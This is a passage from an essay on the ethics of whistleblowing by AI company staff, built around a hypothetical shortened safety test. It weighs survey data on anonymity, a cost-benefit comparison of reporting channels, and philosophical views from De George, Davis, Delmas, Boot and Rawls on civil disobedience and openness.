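Surveys of a whole workforce avoid some of this. The US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) used a 2010 survey of more than 40,000 federal employees, most of them unknown to the public. About 36% of those identified as the source of a report said that in the past year they had suffered reprisal or a threat of it. The Board suggests that some may have misread a manager's motives. The survey also reached only current employees, so it would have missed most people who had been fired.

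### The rise from 24% to 58%

Anonymity seems to have become more common among people who report wrongdoing in the US government. In Merit Systems Protection Board surveys, the share of these people who said nobody had identified them as the source rose from 24% in 1980 to 58% in 2010. The National Communication Association's *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery* (2025), a summary of a scholarly article, wrongly presents the same percentages as a rise in US whistleblowers' desire to remain anonymous.

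| Survey year | Employees covered | Reporters whom nobody identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 14 agencies | 24% |
| 1983 | The same 14 agencies | 41% |
| 1983 | Executive branch | 39% |
| 1992 | Federal employees | 47% |
| 2010 | Federal employees | 58% |

Staying unidentified differs from wanting anonymity, because someone can ask for secrecy and fail to get it, or take no precautions and still go unnoticed. The confusion goes back to the Board's own report on the early surveys, *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), which said that the jump to 41% "would appear to indicate an increasing desire for anonymity". The 1980 figure also covers a narrower group of agencies than the 2010 one. Half of the rise took place in the first three years, within the same agencies, so it was not a steady 30-year trend.

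A separate question in the 2010 survey went to all employees. Eighty per cent said that being able to report wrongdoing without disclosing their identity would be important or very important to them.

The Association's summary links the supposed change in wishes to a significant increase in retaliation over the same period, but that increase is also uncertain. In 1980, about 20% of identified reporters described a reprisal or a threat. The 2010 figure of 36% came from a differently worded question. On a 2010 question closer to the 1980 wording, 22% reported an actual reprisal and 13% a threat. Some people may have reported both, so the comparable 2010 figure could be anywhere from 22% to 35%.

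The early surveys also cannot show that anonymity protects people. The 1984 report left unidentified reporters out of its reprisal figures because the Board assumed they had suffered no reprisals. If someone reported anonymously and later suffered a reprisal, the Board assumed that the agency had identified them.

More recent figures from company hotlines suggest that many employees withhold their names when they easily can. Workplace Journal's *Digital whistleblowing reaches record levels as employee anonymity rises* (2026) reports that 56% of submissions to Safecall, which runs such hotlines, were anonymous, and that the share of named reports had fallen from 37% in 2019 to 25%. Safecall doesn't count concerns that employees raise only with their managers, so the anonymous share of all workplace reports is probably lower than 56%.

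### Choosing a channel

Many employees start with their managers. In the 2010 federal survey, a third of those who saw wrongdoing told their immediate supervisor and 0.6% told the news media. The famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported outside their organizations far more often, even with their first reports.

Inaction, like retaliation, may push people to report externally. A journalist wrote in Transformer that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the press. Ninety per cent of federal employees said that whether someone would correct the problem would be important to their decision to report it, and the Board concluded that this mattered more to them than the personal consequences.

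The researcher in the shortened-test case could compare channels by weighing the chance of a correction against the risk of retaliation. If she values a correction, meaning that the company runs the full six-week test, at 100, each channel's score is 100 multiplied by the chance that a report there would bring about the correction, minus the expected harm from retaliation. The expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a harm of 60 with a 50% chance of happening would subtract 30. All the numbers here are invented.

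| Channel | Chance of correction | Expected benefit | Expected retaliation cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named internal report | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Anonymous internal report | 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Report to a regulator | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Confidential report to the press | 0.4 | 40 | 18 | 22 |

Going to the press has the highest value, 22, even though a named internal report is more likely to get the test run again. If the company halves the expected harm to her from a named internal report, from 30 to 15, that report's value rises to 35 and she goes to her manager. Any reduction to below 28 would be enough to make the named report the better option. A company that wants to avoid press coverage therefore has a selfish reason to protect employees who complain internally, provided those employees believe the protection is real.

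A regulator could also attract her report, but only by becoming more effective. Retaliation subtracts just 5 from the value of reporting to it, so even perfect secrecy would raise that value only to 20, which is still below the press's. The regulator would move ahead of the press if its chance of securing a correction rose from 0.2 to above 0.27.

Moral motives affect this calculation only through the value of 100 placed on the correction, and changing that value can change which option ranks first. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied acted partly for moral reasons. If the researcher thinks the model could help someone kill thousands of people, she might value the correction at 200. A named internal report is then worth 70 and going to the press 62, so with these odds the more concerned employee takes the greater personal risk. If she values the correction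 at 50, the regulator ranks first with 5, and a named internal report has a negative value.

The table leaves out loyalty and harm to colleagues. Some employees would feel that calling a reporter betrayed their team, whatever the odds, and others would feel they owed the company a chance to correct itself first. If a newspaper publishes the story, the company may punish the wrong person among the nine who knew. The calculation also assumes that the researcher is right about the danger. If she is wrong, a public accusation would damage her colleagues' reputations for no benefit.

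The four rows leave out some channels, such as a confidential report to the board. Peer Jacob Svenkerud, communications director of Norway's national lottery, confidentially told its board chairman that the chief executive was misusing company funds. The chief executive was gone within six months, and Svenkerud's identity stayed secret for 29 months although 17 other people knew it. One success isn't enough to establish how often this works, and it depended on a chairman willing to act against the chief executive.

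Real disclosers can try one channel after another, which the table does not account for. Starting with a manager may make later steps more dangerous, because an employee who has complained by name becomes the obvious suspect when the story reaches a newspaper. One federal inspector general advised against anonymity for employees who had already raised the matter with management. If a failed internal report increased the researcher's expected loss from going to the press from 18 to 40, and the chance of a correction stayed at 0.4, going to the press would have no net expected value for her.

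## When is an employee justified in taking a safety concern outside the company?

An employee who could safely go outside the company might still be wrong to do so. Most philosophers who write about whistleblowing think it needs a justification, because the employee breaks a promise or a duty that normally deserves respect. Most also think a serious enough danger can justify it. They disagree mainly about whether the employee must tell the company first, and about when speaking out is a duty rather than just permissible.

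### What counts against disclosure

The researcher in the shortened-test case has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and a promise she made freely gives her a moral reason to keep quiet. *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2018) gives two arguments for keeping such promises. The first, from Immanuel Kant, is that nobody would believe a promise if people broke promises whenever it suited them. The second, from John Rawls, is that someone who benefits from the practice of promising but breaks her own word is a free-rider. Boot was writing about officials who leak state secrets, but both arguments apply equally to company secrets.

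What she promised to do also matters. Delmas points out that a gangster in *The Sopranos* who promises his boss to kill rivals has no duty to kill them. Boot accepts this about murder but thinks secrecy is different, because an official in a reasonably just state can normally keep secrets without doing anything terrible. The same is true of most of an AI company's secrets. A researcher who never discusses a model's design, for example, wrongs nobody. But in version A, the company has published a false account of the test, so her silence helps to keep the deception going, and a promise to help deceive people about a danger has little moral force.

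On a stricter view, the employee should not weigh her promise against anything. Delmas discusses this view using Joseph Raz's idea of an "exclusionary" duty, which requires a person to disregard opposing reasons. Delmas replies with the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee's argument that the formal rules of a job are too general to capture all the moral responsibilities that make the job worth having, and that the responsibilities should usually come first when the two conflict. A company employs safety researchers to find out whether its models are dangerous. If a confidentiality rule stops a finding from reaching anyone who would act on it, obeying the rule defeats the purpose of the job.

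*Whistle-blowing and morality* cites an American engineering society's code that puts public safety before the duty to the employer. AI researchers don't have to belong to a profession with such a code, so they may have a contract but no professional code to weigh against it.

Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe a company loyalty. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* describes several positions. Norman Bowie thinks whistleblowing is disloyal even when it is justified. Ronald Duska thinks nobody owes a company loyalty. Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers think employees can owe loyalty to the company's stated aims. Some AI developers have published commitments to safety, and on this view an employee who revealed that her company had broken one would be acting loyally.

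The risk to colleagues is a strong reason against anonymous disclosure. If an employee disclosed a test that eight other people knew about, suspicion would also fall on them, and none of them agreed to take that risk. But the people a dangerous model could hurt did not agree to a risk either, and there are far more of them.

Disclosure can also damage trust. Henry Kissinger complained that whoever leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, wanted to undermine confidence in the government. Delmas agrees that leaks undermine confidence, but she argues that trust in an institution is worth preserving only if the institution deserves it. In version A, the public trusts a false safety report.

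*The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) says the most common objection to leaking state secrets is that the leaker takes a larger say than her fellow citizens in a decision that belongs to all of them. Voters did not choose an AI company's managers, so this objection doesn't apply directly to the company's employees, but an employee who discloses a safety concern still decides for others. If nine people know about a test, any one of them can overrule the other eight by disclosing it, and nobody can take the disclosure back.

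Suppose shortening the test was harmless, and each of the nine has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding it was dangerous and telling a reporter. The chance that at least one does so is 37%. If the danger is real and each has an independent 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that somebody does is 87%. People who have seen the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower both figures. Still, an employee who worries that she might be the one in error has good reason to ask someone better informed before going public.

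### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George built that step into the best-known test for going public about a dangerous product. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
- they have told their superiors about their concern;
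- their immediate superiors have not dealt with it, and they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

De George thinks they have a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

- they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong;
- there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

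In De George's view, an employee without documents may go public but does not have to. This is generous to her and rather hard on the people she accuses, which raises a separate question of fairness. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes two other writers on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who hold that an engineer has a duty to go public whenever the conditions for permission are met.

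Taken literally, the requirement to exhaust every channel could delay disclosure for months, since a board may meet only a few times a year. Later versions are less strict. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* gives one in which disclosure by someone who has not told her supervisor is "not clearly justifiable", which leaves some room for exceptions. Kenyon's *Repercussions and responsibility* summarises another, which requires employees to use internal channels only as far as is reasonable and safe.

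Kenyon objects that even this version assumes a typical whistleblower for whom complaining to a manager is fairly safe. Complaining is safer for employees with seniority and credibility, and prejudice affects who has those advantages. She proposes that the duty to report should be stronger for people with more protection. At an AI developer, a well-known research director would then have a stronger duty than a new employee whose visa depends on the job. But the new employee may be the only one of the two who knows about the problem.

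### Davis's objections

The philosopher Michael Davis thought that De George's approach did not fit what whistleblowers actually do. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, wrote that he was concerned with "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". His three objections concern burden, missing harm and failure:

- Whistleblowers usually pay a heavy price, so a duty that applies only at reasonable cost would apply to few of them.
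- Many reveal fraud or deceit that puts nobody in physical danger.
- Many fail to prevent the harm they report.

Davis's test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger and, after the crew had died, testified to the presidential commission on the disaster. If preventing the harm were the only reason to speak out, his testimony would have had no point, yet most people think he was right to give it.

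Davis based the duty on complicity instead. In Kenyon's summary, an employee has a duty to speak out if she learned of the problem through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, believes the organisation is doing something morally wrong, and believes her own involvement contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue if she stays silent. These beliefs must be justified and true. She doesn't have to show that disclosure will succeed or that anyone will be harmed.

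The argument from complicity fits safety staff at AI developers well, because their work helps persuade other people that a model is safe. A researcher who ran part of the five-day test has contributed to whatever the company says about it. Resigning might not end her complicity if the company kept citing her results.

But Davis's theory is too narrow. Someone in the accounts department who found proof that a model was about to be used in an attack would have contributed almost nothing to the danger, so she would have little or no duty under the theory. Yet surely she should tell someone. Defenders of De George's view also argue that Davis misread both the view and some of the famous cases. The two theories are compatible as reasons for speaking out, since an employee can have one duty because she could prevent a harm and another because she is helping to cause it.

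### Secrets the public ought to debate

Unlike these two theories, Delmas's account of leaking state secrets deals directly with a policy that might be acceptable but that nobody outside has had a chance to discuss. She calls such leaking "political vigilantism". An ordinary vigilante takes over the job of the police, while a political vigilante crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses its power. A traitor also crosses those boundaries, but tries to weaken the institutions that protect the state.

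Political vigilantism is wrong in a democracy unless something outweighs the wrong, because citizens have decided together, through their elected representatives, who controls which secrets. In a dictatorship it may not be wrong at all. Delmas's example is the artist Ai Weiwei, who published a list of the children killed in China's 2008 Sichuan earthquake after the government failed to record the casualties.

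She thinks a leak can be justified in a democracy under three conditions:

- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The leaker has already tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless she has reason to think they would be useless.
- The leaker takes serious precautions to minimise harm, for example by editing the documents and choosing the recipient carefully.

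The hidden policy need not be illegal. Delmas cites the count of deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan that Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, leaked in 2010. Keeping a count was not wrong, but the White House had denied having one. Delmas also defends Edward Snowden on the second condition. He revealed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance without first complaining to his superiors, but four people had already tried lawful routes. One of them, Thomas Drake, had gone to his superiors, two inspectors general and both congressional intelligence committees. Prosecutors later charged him under the Espionage Act, though they dropped those charges just before the trial.

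The conditions apply other things being equal, so a disclosure that fails one of them may still be justified. Delmas thinks Manning took too little care with diplomatic cables that identified people who had spoken to US officials in confidence. In her view, this weakened the justification for the leak but did not necessarily destroy it, because the public debate benefited so much.

Most of the case against vigilantism does not apply to company secrets. Citizens of a democracy helped decide what their government may hide, whereas a company's managers decide for themselves what to keep confidential. An employee who discloses company secrets therefore has less to justify than an official who discloses state secrets. She still has to consider her promise of confidentiality and the harm she might cause, and if her employer does classified work for a government, the argument about state secrets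 applies in full.

The case for disclosure is weaker for a company than for a government, because citizens have a claim to know what their government does in their name but no general claim to know how a company runs its projects. Delmas's reasoning suggests that they do have such a claim when a company exposes outsiders to a grave risk they cannot see. That claim would cover the results of testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not a delayed product launch.

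### Evidence, motive and the right to be wrong

Kumar and Santoro also write about government secrets, but they ask more of the discloser than De George does. The discloser must not reveal anything she knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. The information must also be relevant to its audience and serve the public interest, which for them means revealing an injustice or a violation of rights that the victims do not know about.

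Under Kumar and Santoro's test of intent, a disclosure passes if the discloser expects to risk more harm to herself than she expects to gain. Someone with mixed motives, such as resentment of her boss, can still pass, but anonymity can change the result. Suppose a researcher who gives her name has a 30% chance of losing shares worth $500,000, an expected loss of $150,000. Anonymity cuts the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $10,000. If she also owns shares in a rival company that would gain $20,000 from the news, she passes the test under her own name and fails it anonymously, although her information and motives are the same. Kumar and Santoro admit that the test alone is not enough. They also defend anonymous disclosure where the law gives no protection, provided that it serves the public interest and is properly supported by evidence.

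The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects that leakers never know enough to foresee the consequences of a leak. Kumar and Santoro correctly reply that this is true of every choice under uncertainty, so his standard would rule out all disclosure. But an employee can often learn more by asking a question, and Sagar's objection is much stronger against someone who has not tried to.

Boot doubts that people have a moral right to leak, because such a right would protect them even when they were wrong to leak, just as the right to free speech protects foolish opinions. David Lefkowitz defends a right of this kind to civil disobedience because reasonable people disagree about justice. Boot thinks it cannot extend to state secrets, because a leaker undoes the authorities' decision at once instead of asking them to change it, as protesters do, and the damage can be severe. During the Second World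 War, a US naval officer leaked decoded Japanese messages to a journalist. If Japan had noticed, it would almost certainly have changed its codes.

Boot would instead let leakers argue that a particular disclosure was justified. They would have to show that it revealed grave wrongdoing, that they had tried more discreet channels and that they had minimised the harm. A leak about something trivial would fail the first condition, however carefully it was edited. For an AI employee, the argument that leaks can do irreversible damage matters more than the argument that leakers usurp political power. Nobody could take back a leaked set of questions and answers about making a pathogen. Disclosing the length of a test carries no such danger, so an honest mistake about it deserves more tolerance.

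### Must the company hear first?

Kumar and Santoro think going outside is unjustified when an organisation has a working internal procedure. Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, give internal reporting a larger role. They think reporting is a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds itself to account, while whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent is praiseworthy but not required. On this view, a researcher who tells the safety committee about a shortened test is doing her job and needs no special courage or excuse.

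Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, argues that disclosure should be a last resort, not a routine practice. He adds that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to stop wrongdoing, and so in their responsibility. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that Ceva and Bocchiola's approach relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. This is a serious problem for an employee whose managers ordered the conduct she wants to report.

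Employees who try official channels before going to the media can still be punished. Richard Boyle reported a practice at the Australian Taxation Office internally, then to the tax ombudsman, and went to the media when nothing happened. According to Martin (2025), the office stopped the practice after the media coverage, but also fired Boyle and took him to court. Martin concludes that official protection often fails and that workers would do better to learn how to leak anonymously.

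*Pre-emptive Anonymous Whistleblowing* (Rocha and Song, 2012) argues that when the potential harm is severe, anonymity gives more employees a moral duty to report it. People usually excuse employees from this duty because reporting could end their careers, and anonymity lowers that risk. Telling a superior first would reveal who they are, so they may go straight to someone who can act. A regulator would qualify, and a member of the company's own board might, so employees need not go to a journalist.

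The argument is sound but incomplete, because anonymity can also make a report less effective. Anonymity strengthens the duty to report only if it reduces the expected harm to the employee by more than it reduces the report's chance of success. If only nine people could have been the source, it may not reduce that harm much.

Skipping the manager also has a drawback, because the manager might order a new test the next day or give an explanation that saves the researcher from raising a false alarm. An anonymous internal report keeps some of these benefits. The company would learn that one of nine people is unhappy, but the report would not single her out as a signed complaint would. She could set a deadline, after which she would go to a regulator.

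Boot says a leaker may skip the discreet channels when they would be futile, when using them would lead to reprisals or the destruction of evidence, or when there is an imminent risk to life, health or the environment. These exceptions seem about right for companies too. They apply more easily in version A, where somebody has already published a falsehood and might destroy the records that prove it. In version B, an innocent explanation is more likely, so the researcher has more reason to ask for one.

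### The two versions compared

The table applies each account to the shortened-test case. Delmas, Boot, and Kumar and Santoro wrote about governments, so their rows extend their reasoning to a company.

| Account | Version A: the company lied | Version B: no lie and no broken law |
|---|---|---|
| De George | May go public if serious harm is likely and internal channels have failed | The same |
| Davis | Has a duty if her work supports the false report | Has a duty only if cutting the test really was wrong |
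| Delmas | Justified once lawful routes have failed | Justified if the public ought to debate such tests |
| Kumar and Santoro | Justified with evidence, if internal procedures do not work | Doubtful, since she must show an injustice |
| Boot | Justified as a last resort | Justified only if the secrecy blocks debate on a major policy |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | Duty to report internally | Duty to report internally if the company broke its own policy |
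| Song | Duty to report anonymously if the harm could be severe | Unclear, since there may be no malfeasance |

De George's conditions give the same permission in both versions because they depend on the harm the product will do, and the model is equally dangerous whether or not the company lied about testing it. This seems to overlook the lie in version A, which prevents customers and officials from protecting themselves. Davis and Delmas can both explain why that lie is wrong even if the model turns out to be harmless.

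The accounts differ most over version B. Davis requires the employee's belief to be true, so if the early results had made further testing pointless, she never had a duty to disclose, even though she could not have known that. Delmas can justify disclosure without deciding whether the company was right, because a good policy can still deserve debate. For Ceva and Bocchiola, the answer depends largely on whether the six weeks came from the company's safety policy or from a project plan, though the danger is the same either way.

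### When the harm is uncertain and the risk is legal

De George's first condition concerns harm that a product "will" do, but an AI researcher can rarely say that a model will do harm. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the five-day test missed a dangerous ability and that someone then uses the model to kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is ten. An engineer who knew that a faulty brake would kill ten people would easily meet the condition, so it would be strange to ignore the same expected loss because it comes from a small chance of a catastrophe.

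But a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths also comes to ten expected deaths, and nobody can check an estimate like that. If such estimates were enough, almost any employee who was frightened of AI could justify leaking almost anything. Requiring proof of the danger would be too strict, since the missing five weeks were meant for finding out whether there was a danger.

The researcher can avoid part of this problem by separating what she knows from what she fears. She can document that a test planned for six weeks took five days. Although she cannot document that the model is dangerous, she does not need to if her purpose is to let a regulator or an independent expert judge whether the test was adequate. The evidence that De George asks for, as do Kumar and Santoro, then concerns the test, which she saw, and her claim remains true even if the model proves safe. She still needs some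 reason to think that the missing weeks mattered, such as earlier tests that found a danger only in their later stages.

The fact that the company broke no law matters less than it might seem. Legislators may have considered the risk and accepted it, or they may never have heard of it. Boot's category of "procedural wrongdoing" is useful here. It covers major policies that a government carries out in secret, so that people who might reasonably object never get the chance. One shortened test is probably too small to qualify. A company's practice of cutting its tests for catastrophic risks whenever a release date approached would fit much better.

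Legality does affect what she should say and to whom. In version B she has no grounds to accuse anyone of fraud, and a news story that implied it would be unfair to her colleagues. If the company will not explain the change, she has a good case for telling a regulator or legislator, who could ask for the results or change the rules, how long the test took. Her case for going to the press is weaker unless officials ignore her or the danger is too urgent to wait for them.

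## Must a legitimate protest be open and civil?

An employee who has good reasons to disclose and chooses a suitable recipient may still face the objection that she should have done so openly. This objection comes mostly from the theory of civil disobedience, the deliberate breaking of a law as a protest. Martin Luther King said that civil rights activists broke the law "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty", unlike the segregationists who also broke it. An employee who anonymously sends test results to a newspaper acts secretly and hopes to avoid any penalty. King's standard fits her case poorly, because she may have broken no law and the penalty she fears comes from her employer, but some of the reasons behind it still matter.

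### Rawls's case for openness

John Rawls gives the most influential definition of civil disobedience in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice*. He defines it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or a government policy. The protester appeals to a sense of justice that she thinks most citizens share.

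Rawls compares this kind of protest to public speech. The protester is speaking to her fellow citizens, so she acts in front of them and gives fair notice. If she acted in secret, they might not know whether they had seen a protest or an ordinary crime.

Rawls also thinks openness shows sincerity, because it is hard to convince other people, or even to be sure oneself, that one broke the law out of conscience. A protester who acts openly and accepts the legal consequences gives "bond of one's sincerity", much as a defendant posts bail. She also shows what Rawls calls fidelity to law, meaning that she objects to a particular law or policy but accepts the legal system as a whole.

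Rawls meant this test for citizens who accept the constitution of a "nearly just" democracy, not for every protest. He used a separate term, "conscientious evasion", for secretly breaking a law on grounds of conscience, and his example was covert disobedience of the laws that required Americans to return people who had escaped from slavery. He did not condemn it, and covert acts are not wrong merely because they fall outside his definition of civil disobedience.

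An anonymous discloser fits neither of Rawls's categories very well. She hides, as someone who shelters a fugitive does, but she also wants the public or an official to hear her.

### The five parts of publicity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* divides the demand for openness, or publicity condition, into five separate demands, all of which Rawls accepted.

| Part | What it requires | Can an unnamed discloser meet it? |
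|---|---|---|
| Open act | The protester does not act covertly | Partly: the information may become public, but she hands it over in secret |
| Named agent | People know who acted | No, although a confidential source's recipient knows |
| Advance warning | She tells the authorities beforehand | Yes, in an unsigned letter, at some risk |
| Taking responsibility | She admits the act and answers for it | Not while she is unnamed, but perhaps later |
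| Appeal to shared principles | She defends the act by principles of justice that citizens share | Yes |

The demand for advance warning is the easiest to reject. Ronald Dworkin and Brian Smart both objected that warning gives the authorities a chance to stop the protest. Anti-nuclear activists who announce that they will trespass on a military base probably won't get in. A company that knew a disclosure was coming could cut off the employee's access to the records or ask a court to silence her.

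If the researcher in the shortened-test case sent her company an unsigned letter saying she would go to a regulator after a set deadline, that would also be an advance warning. Rawls says that civil disobedience may "warn and admonish" but is not itself a threat, and this letter looks a little like a threat. But she asks for nothing for herself, and if she would be justified in going to the regulator without any warning, it is hard to see how warning the company first makes her conduct worse.

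People can appeal to shared principles without giving their names. In 2016 the source of the Panama Papers published an unsigned statement of their reasons, which readers could assess without knowing who wrote it. *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2016) argues that a political whistleblower's weighing of the reasons for and against disclosure needs a public justification, which can be based on widely accepted constitutional values and public deliberation. An anonymous whistleblower can appeal to both in an unsigned statement.

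Someone might object to secrecy by citing Immanuel Kant's test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test applies to the maxim and not to the act, so it allows some secrecy. For example, police can openly defend a policy of surprise raids on the mafia even though they cannot publish the date of a raid in advance.

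An employee can defend anonymous disclosure in the same way. She could publicly state the principle that people who would suffer retaliation may report grave dangers without giving their names, and the European Commission has more or less adopted it by advertising a tool for anonymous reports. She would find it much harder to publicly defend the principle "I may secretly leak whatever I dislike." Kant's test can only rule maxims out, so passing it does not show that any particular disclosure is right.

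### Snowden and coming forward later

The demands that protesters give their names and take responsibility are harder to dismiss. Kent Greenawalt, Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman all accept that a protester may act covertly and anonymously, as long as she claims responsibility afterwards. Edward Snowden, for example, secretly copied documents about the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, left Hawaii for Hong Kong, and gave the documents to journalists. After the first stories appeared, he revealed his name and explained why he had acted.

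Brownlee (2016), in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, argues that Snowden fails to meet Rawls's definition of civil disobedience in two ways. He gave no fair notice, and he avoided the legal consequences by going to Hong Kong and then Russia, reportedly asking 21 countries for asylum. But she thinks the fault lies with the definition. The authorities would surely have stopped him if he had warned them, so in serious cases a duty to give notice defeats the purpose of the protest.

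She herself defines civil disobedience more broadly, as a constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law that shows opposition to a law or policy and a desire for lasting change. She thinks Snowden's conduct meets this definition because he tried to engage in dialogue and, by naming himself, accepted the risk of punishment. She cites Joseph Raz, who allowed a protest to begin covertly if the protester later acknowledged it and gave reasons.

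Scheuerman thinks that Snowden also showed fidelity to law. In *What Edward Snowden can teach theorists of conscientious law-breaking*, he argues that a lawbreaker's justification should include legal claims as well as moral and political ones. Snowden made legal arguments and expected an unfair trial. Scheuerman says that a person who submits to secret or arbitrary proceedings risks becoming complicit in the government's attack on the rule of law. In *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance* (2014), he adds that Snowden had no independent global legal system in which to defend his claims, so the Obama administration should have treated him with clemency.

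Brownlee replies that the likely unfairness of the trial is irrelevant to Rawls's condition, which requires only that the protester be willing to accept the legal consequences. She seems right about what Rawls wrote, but Scheuerman's argument better explains why anyone would want the condition. If accepting punishment is supposed to show respect for law, a person can hardly show it by cooperating with a trial that violates basic legal standards. Brownlee herself thinks the link between accepting punishment and respecting the law is weak in both directions. A protester may accept punishment because it is good tactics, or refuse it because the punishment is what she is protesting.

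Delmas takes a different approach from both. She treats openness, giving one's name and taking responsibility as ordinary requirements of civility, and so calls covert acts uncivil. But she leaves open whether a given covert act is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places leaks in this category with riots, sabotage and graffiti. These acts have little in common except that each breaks some rule of civility. This vocabulary has the advantage of removing the temptation to stretch "civil disobedience" to cover every protest one approves of.

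Scholars' choice of label made little difference to their judgment of Snowden. Brownlee thinks he was justified, Scheuerman wanted clemency for him, and Delmas argued that his leaks were suitably constrained. The label would matter more if he had never come forward. Delmas says the journalists working with him advised him to stay anonymous, and she thinks the treatment of earlier NSA whistleblowers would have justified doing so.

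If he had taken that advice, the public would have read the same documents and found them about as useful. His leak would not have been civil disobedience under the accounts that require people to take responsibility afterward. The public would also have lost the chance to question him about his reasons, and his colleagues would have remained under suspicion. These are real drawbacks, but neither shows that the leak itself would have been wrong.

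People who act anonymously may wait decades to identify themselves. Delmas mentions the activists who stole files from an FBI office, revealed that the bureau was spying on dissidents, and hid their identities for 40 years. "Deep Throat", the FBI official who helped the Washington Post report on Watergate, was not publicly named for more than 30 years, although the reporter he met knew who he was. By the time these people came forward, they had little reason to fear punishment. Such late admissions let historians ask questions, but they are therefore weak evidence of sincerity.

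### Is a safety disclosure civil disobedience at all?

Civil disobedience involves breaking a law, and many disclosures do not. The researcher may be acting within the law if she tells a regulator about the five-day test, and may only be breaking her contract if she tells a reporter. The company can sue her for breach of contract, but the breach is not by itself a crime. She could commit a crime by taking documents, or by revealing classified work the company does for a government.

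Much of the case for open protest is about lawbreaking. Citizens can fairly ask someone who breaks a democratically made law to identify herself and explain why, but an employee who breaks only her employer's rules has not overridden a decision the citizens made. Delmas notes that corporate whistleblowers, unlike the leakers of state secrets she defends, often act within the law.

People also do many lawful political things anonymously, most obviously voting. Secret ballots protect voters from employers and others who might punish them for their choice, and few people would call a voter insincere for using one. The comparison is limited because a vote doesn't accuse anybody, but it shows that good citizens can hide their identity to avoid retaliation.

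Whistleblowing has long been compared to civil disobedience. *Civil disobedience and whistleblowing* (Elliston, 1982) treats them as two forms of dissent that raise parallel moral questions. Should dissenters try the prescribed channels first? May they withhold their names? What do they owe to their country or employer, and when may they go beyond the limits these obligations set?

Whether a protester must act openly and whether an employee must do so are similar questions, but they may have different answers. A citizen who dislikes a law can vote, sue or campaign against it, usually without the approval of the people who passed it. An employee's internal complaints may all go to the managers she is accusing. The protester and the employee also have different reasons for hiding their identities. In a democracy that works reasonably well, a peaceful protester can expect a court to limit her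 punishment, whereas an employee may lose her income and her visa without a hearing.

Scheuerman stresses the similarities in a later chapter, *Whistleblowing as Civil Disobedience* (2021). He argues that whistleblowing increasingly fills a role that people used to associate with civil disobedience. His examples include Christopher Wylie, who revealed that the British firm Cambridge Analytica had mined Facebook data to manipulate voters, and the unnamed intelligence official whose complaint about Ukraine helped lead to Donald Trump's first impeachment.

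These examples suggest that anonymous disclosure and civil disobedience have a similar function more than a shared definition. The official who filed the Ukraine complaint used a procedure that Congress had created for intelligence staff, so the complaint was lawful as well as anonymous. It still started a national argument about a president's conduct. If a lawful, anonymous complaint can serve the function of civil disobedience, then that function requires neither lawbreaking nor a public name.

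Defenders of the comparison also argue that Rawls's idea of civility is too demanding for whistleblowers. They hold that a whistleblower who departs from the classic model is responding to her circumstances rather than showing a lack of seriousness. That seems correct, but one could equally conclude that disclosure is a separate form of dissent with its own conditions. Either way, an employee does not have to meet Rawls's conditions merely because some disclosures resemble protests.

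Another reason not to import those conditions is that Rawls wanted to limit civil disobedience mainly to clear violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote. He thought ordinary politics was usually the better place for disputes that depend on complicated evidence, "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". Dworkin objected to anti-nuclear protest on similar grounds, because it depended on judgements about policy. Robert Goodin answered that the line between justice and policy is arbitrary.

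A dispute about whether five days of testing is enough is much more like one about nuclear weapons than one about the right to vote. The researcher's disclosure would probably fail Rawls's conditions even if she signed it. But if she discloses only the length of the test, she gives citizens and officials a fact they need for the ordinary politics Rawls favoured.

### Fidelity to law inside a private company

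Rawls's protester is loyal to a constitution that treats her as an equal citizen. A company's rules have no such standing.

Rawls says that people who freely join a private association, as employees do, have an obligation to it, provided that "the ends of the group are legitimate and its arrangements fair". An ordinary promise to protect a model's design could easily meet this condition, but OpenAI's old exit agreement, which banned criticism for life, would have trouble meeting it. Even a fair confidentiality agreement creates only a duty to the company, which Rawls distinguishes from the duty to comply with a just constitution.

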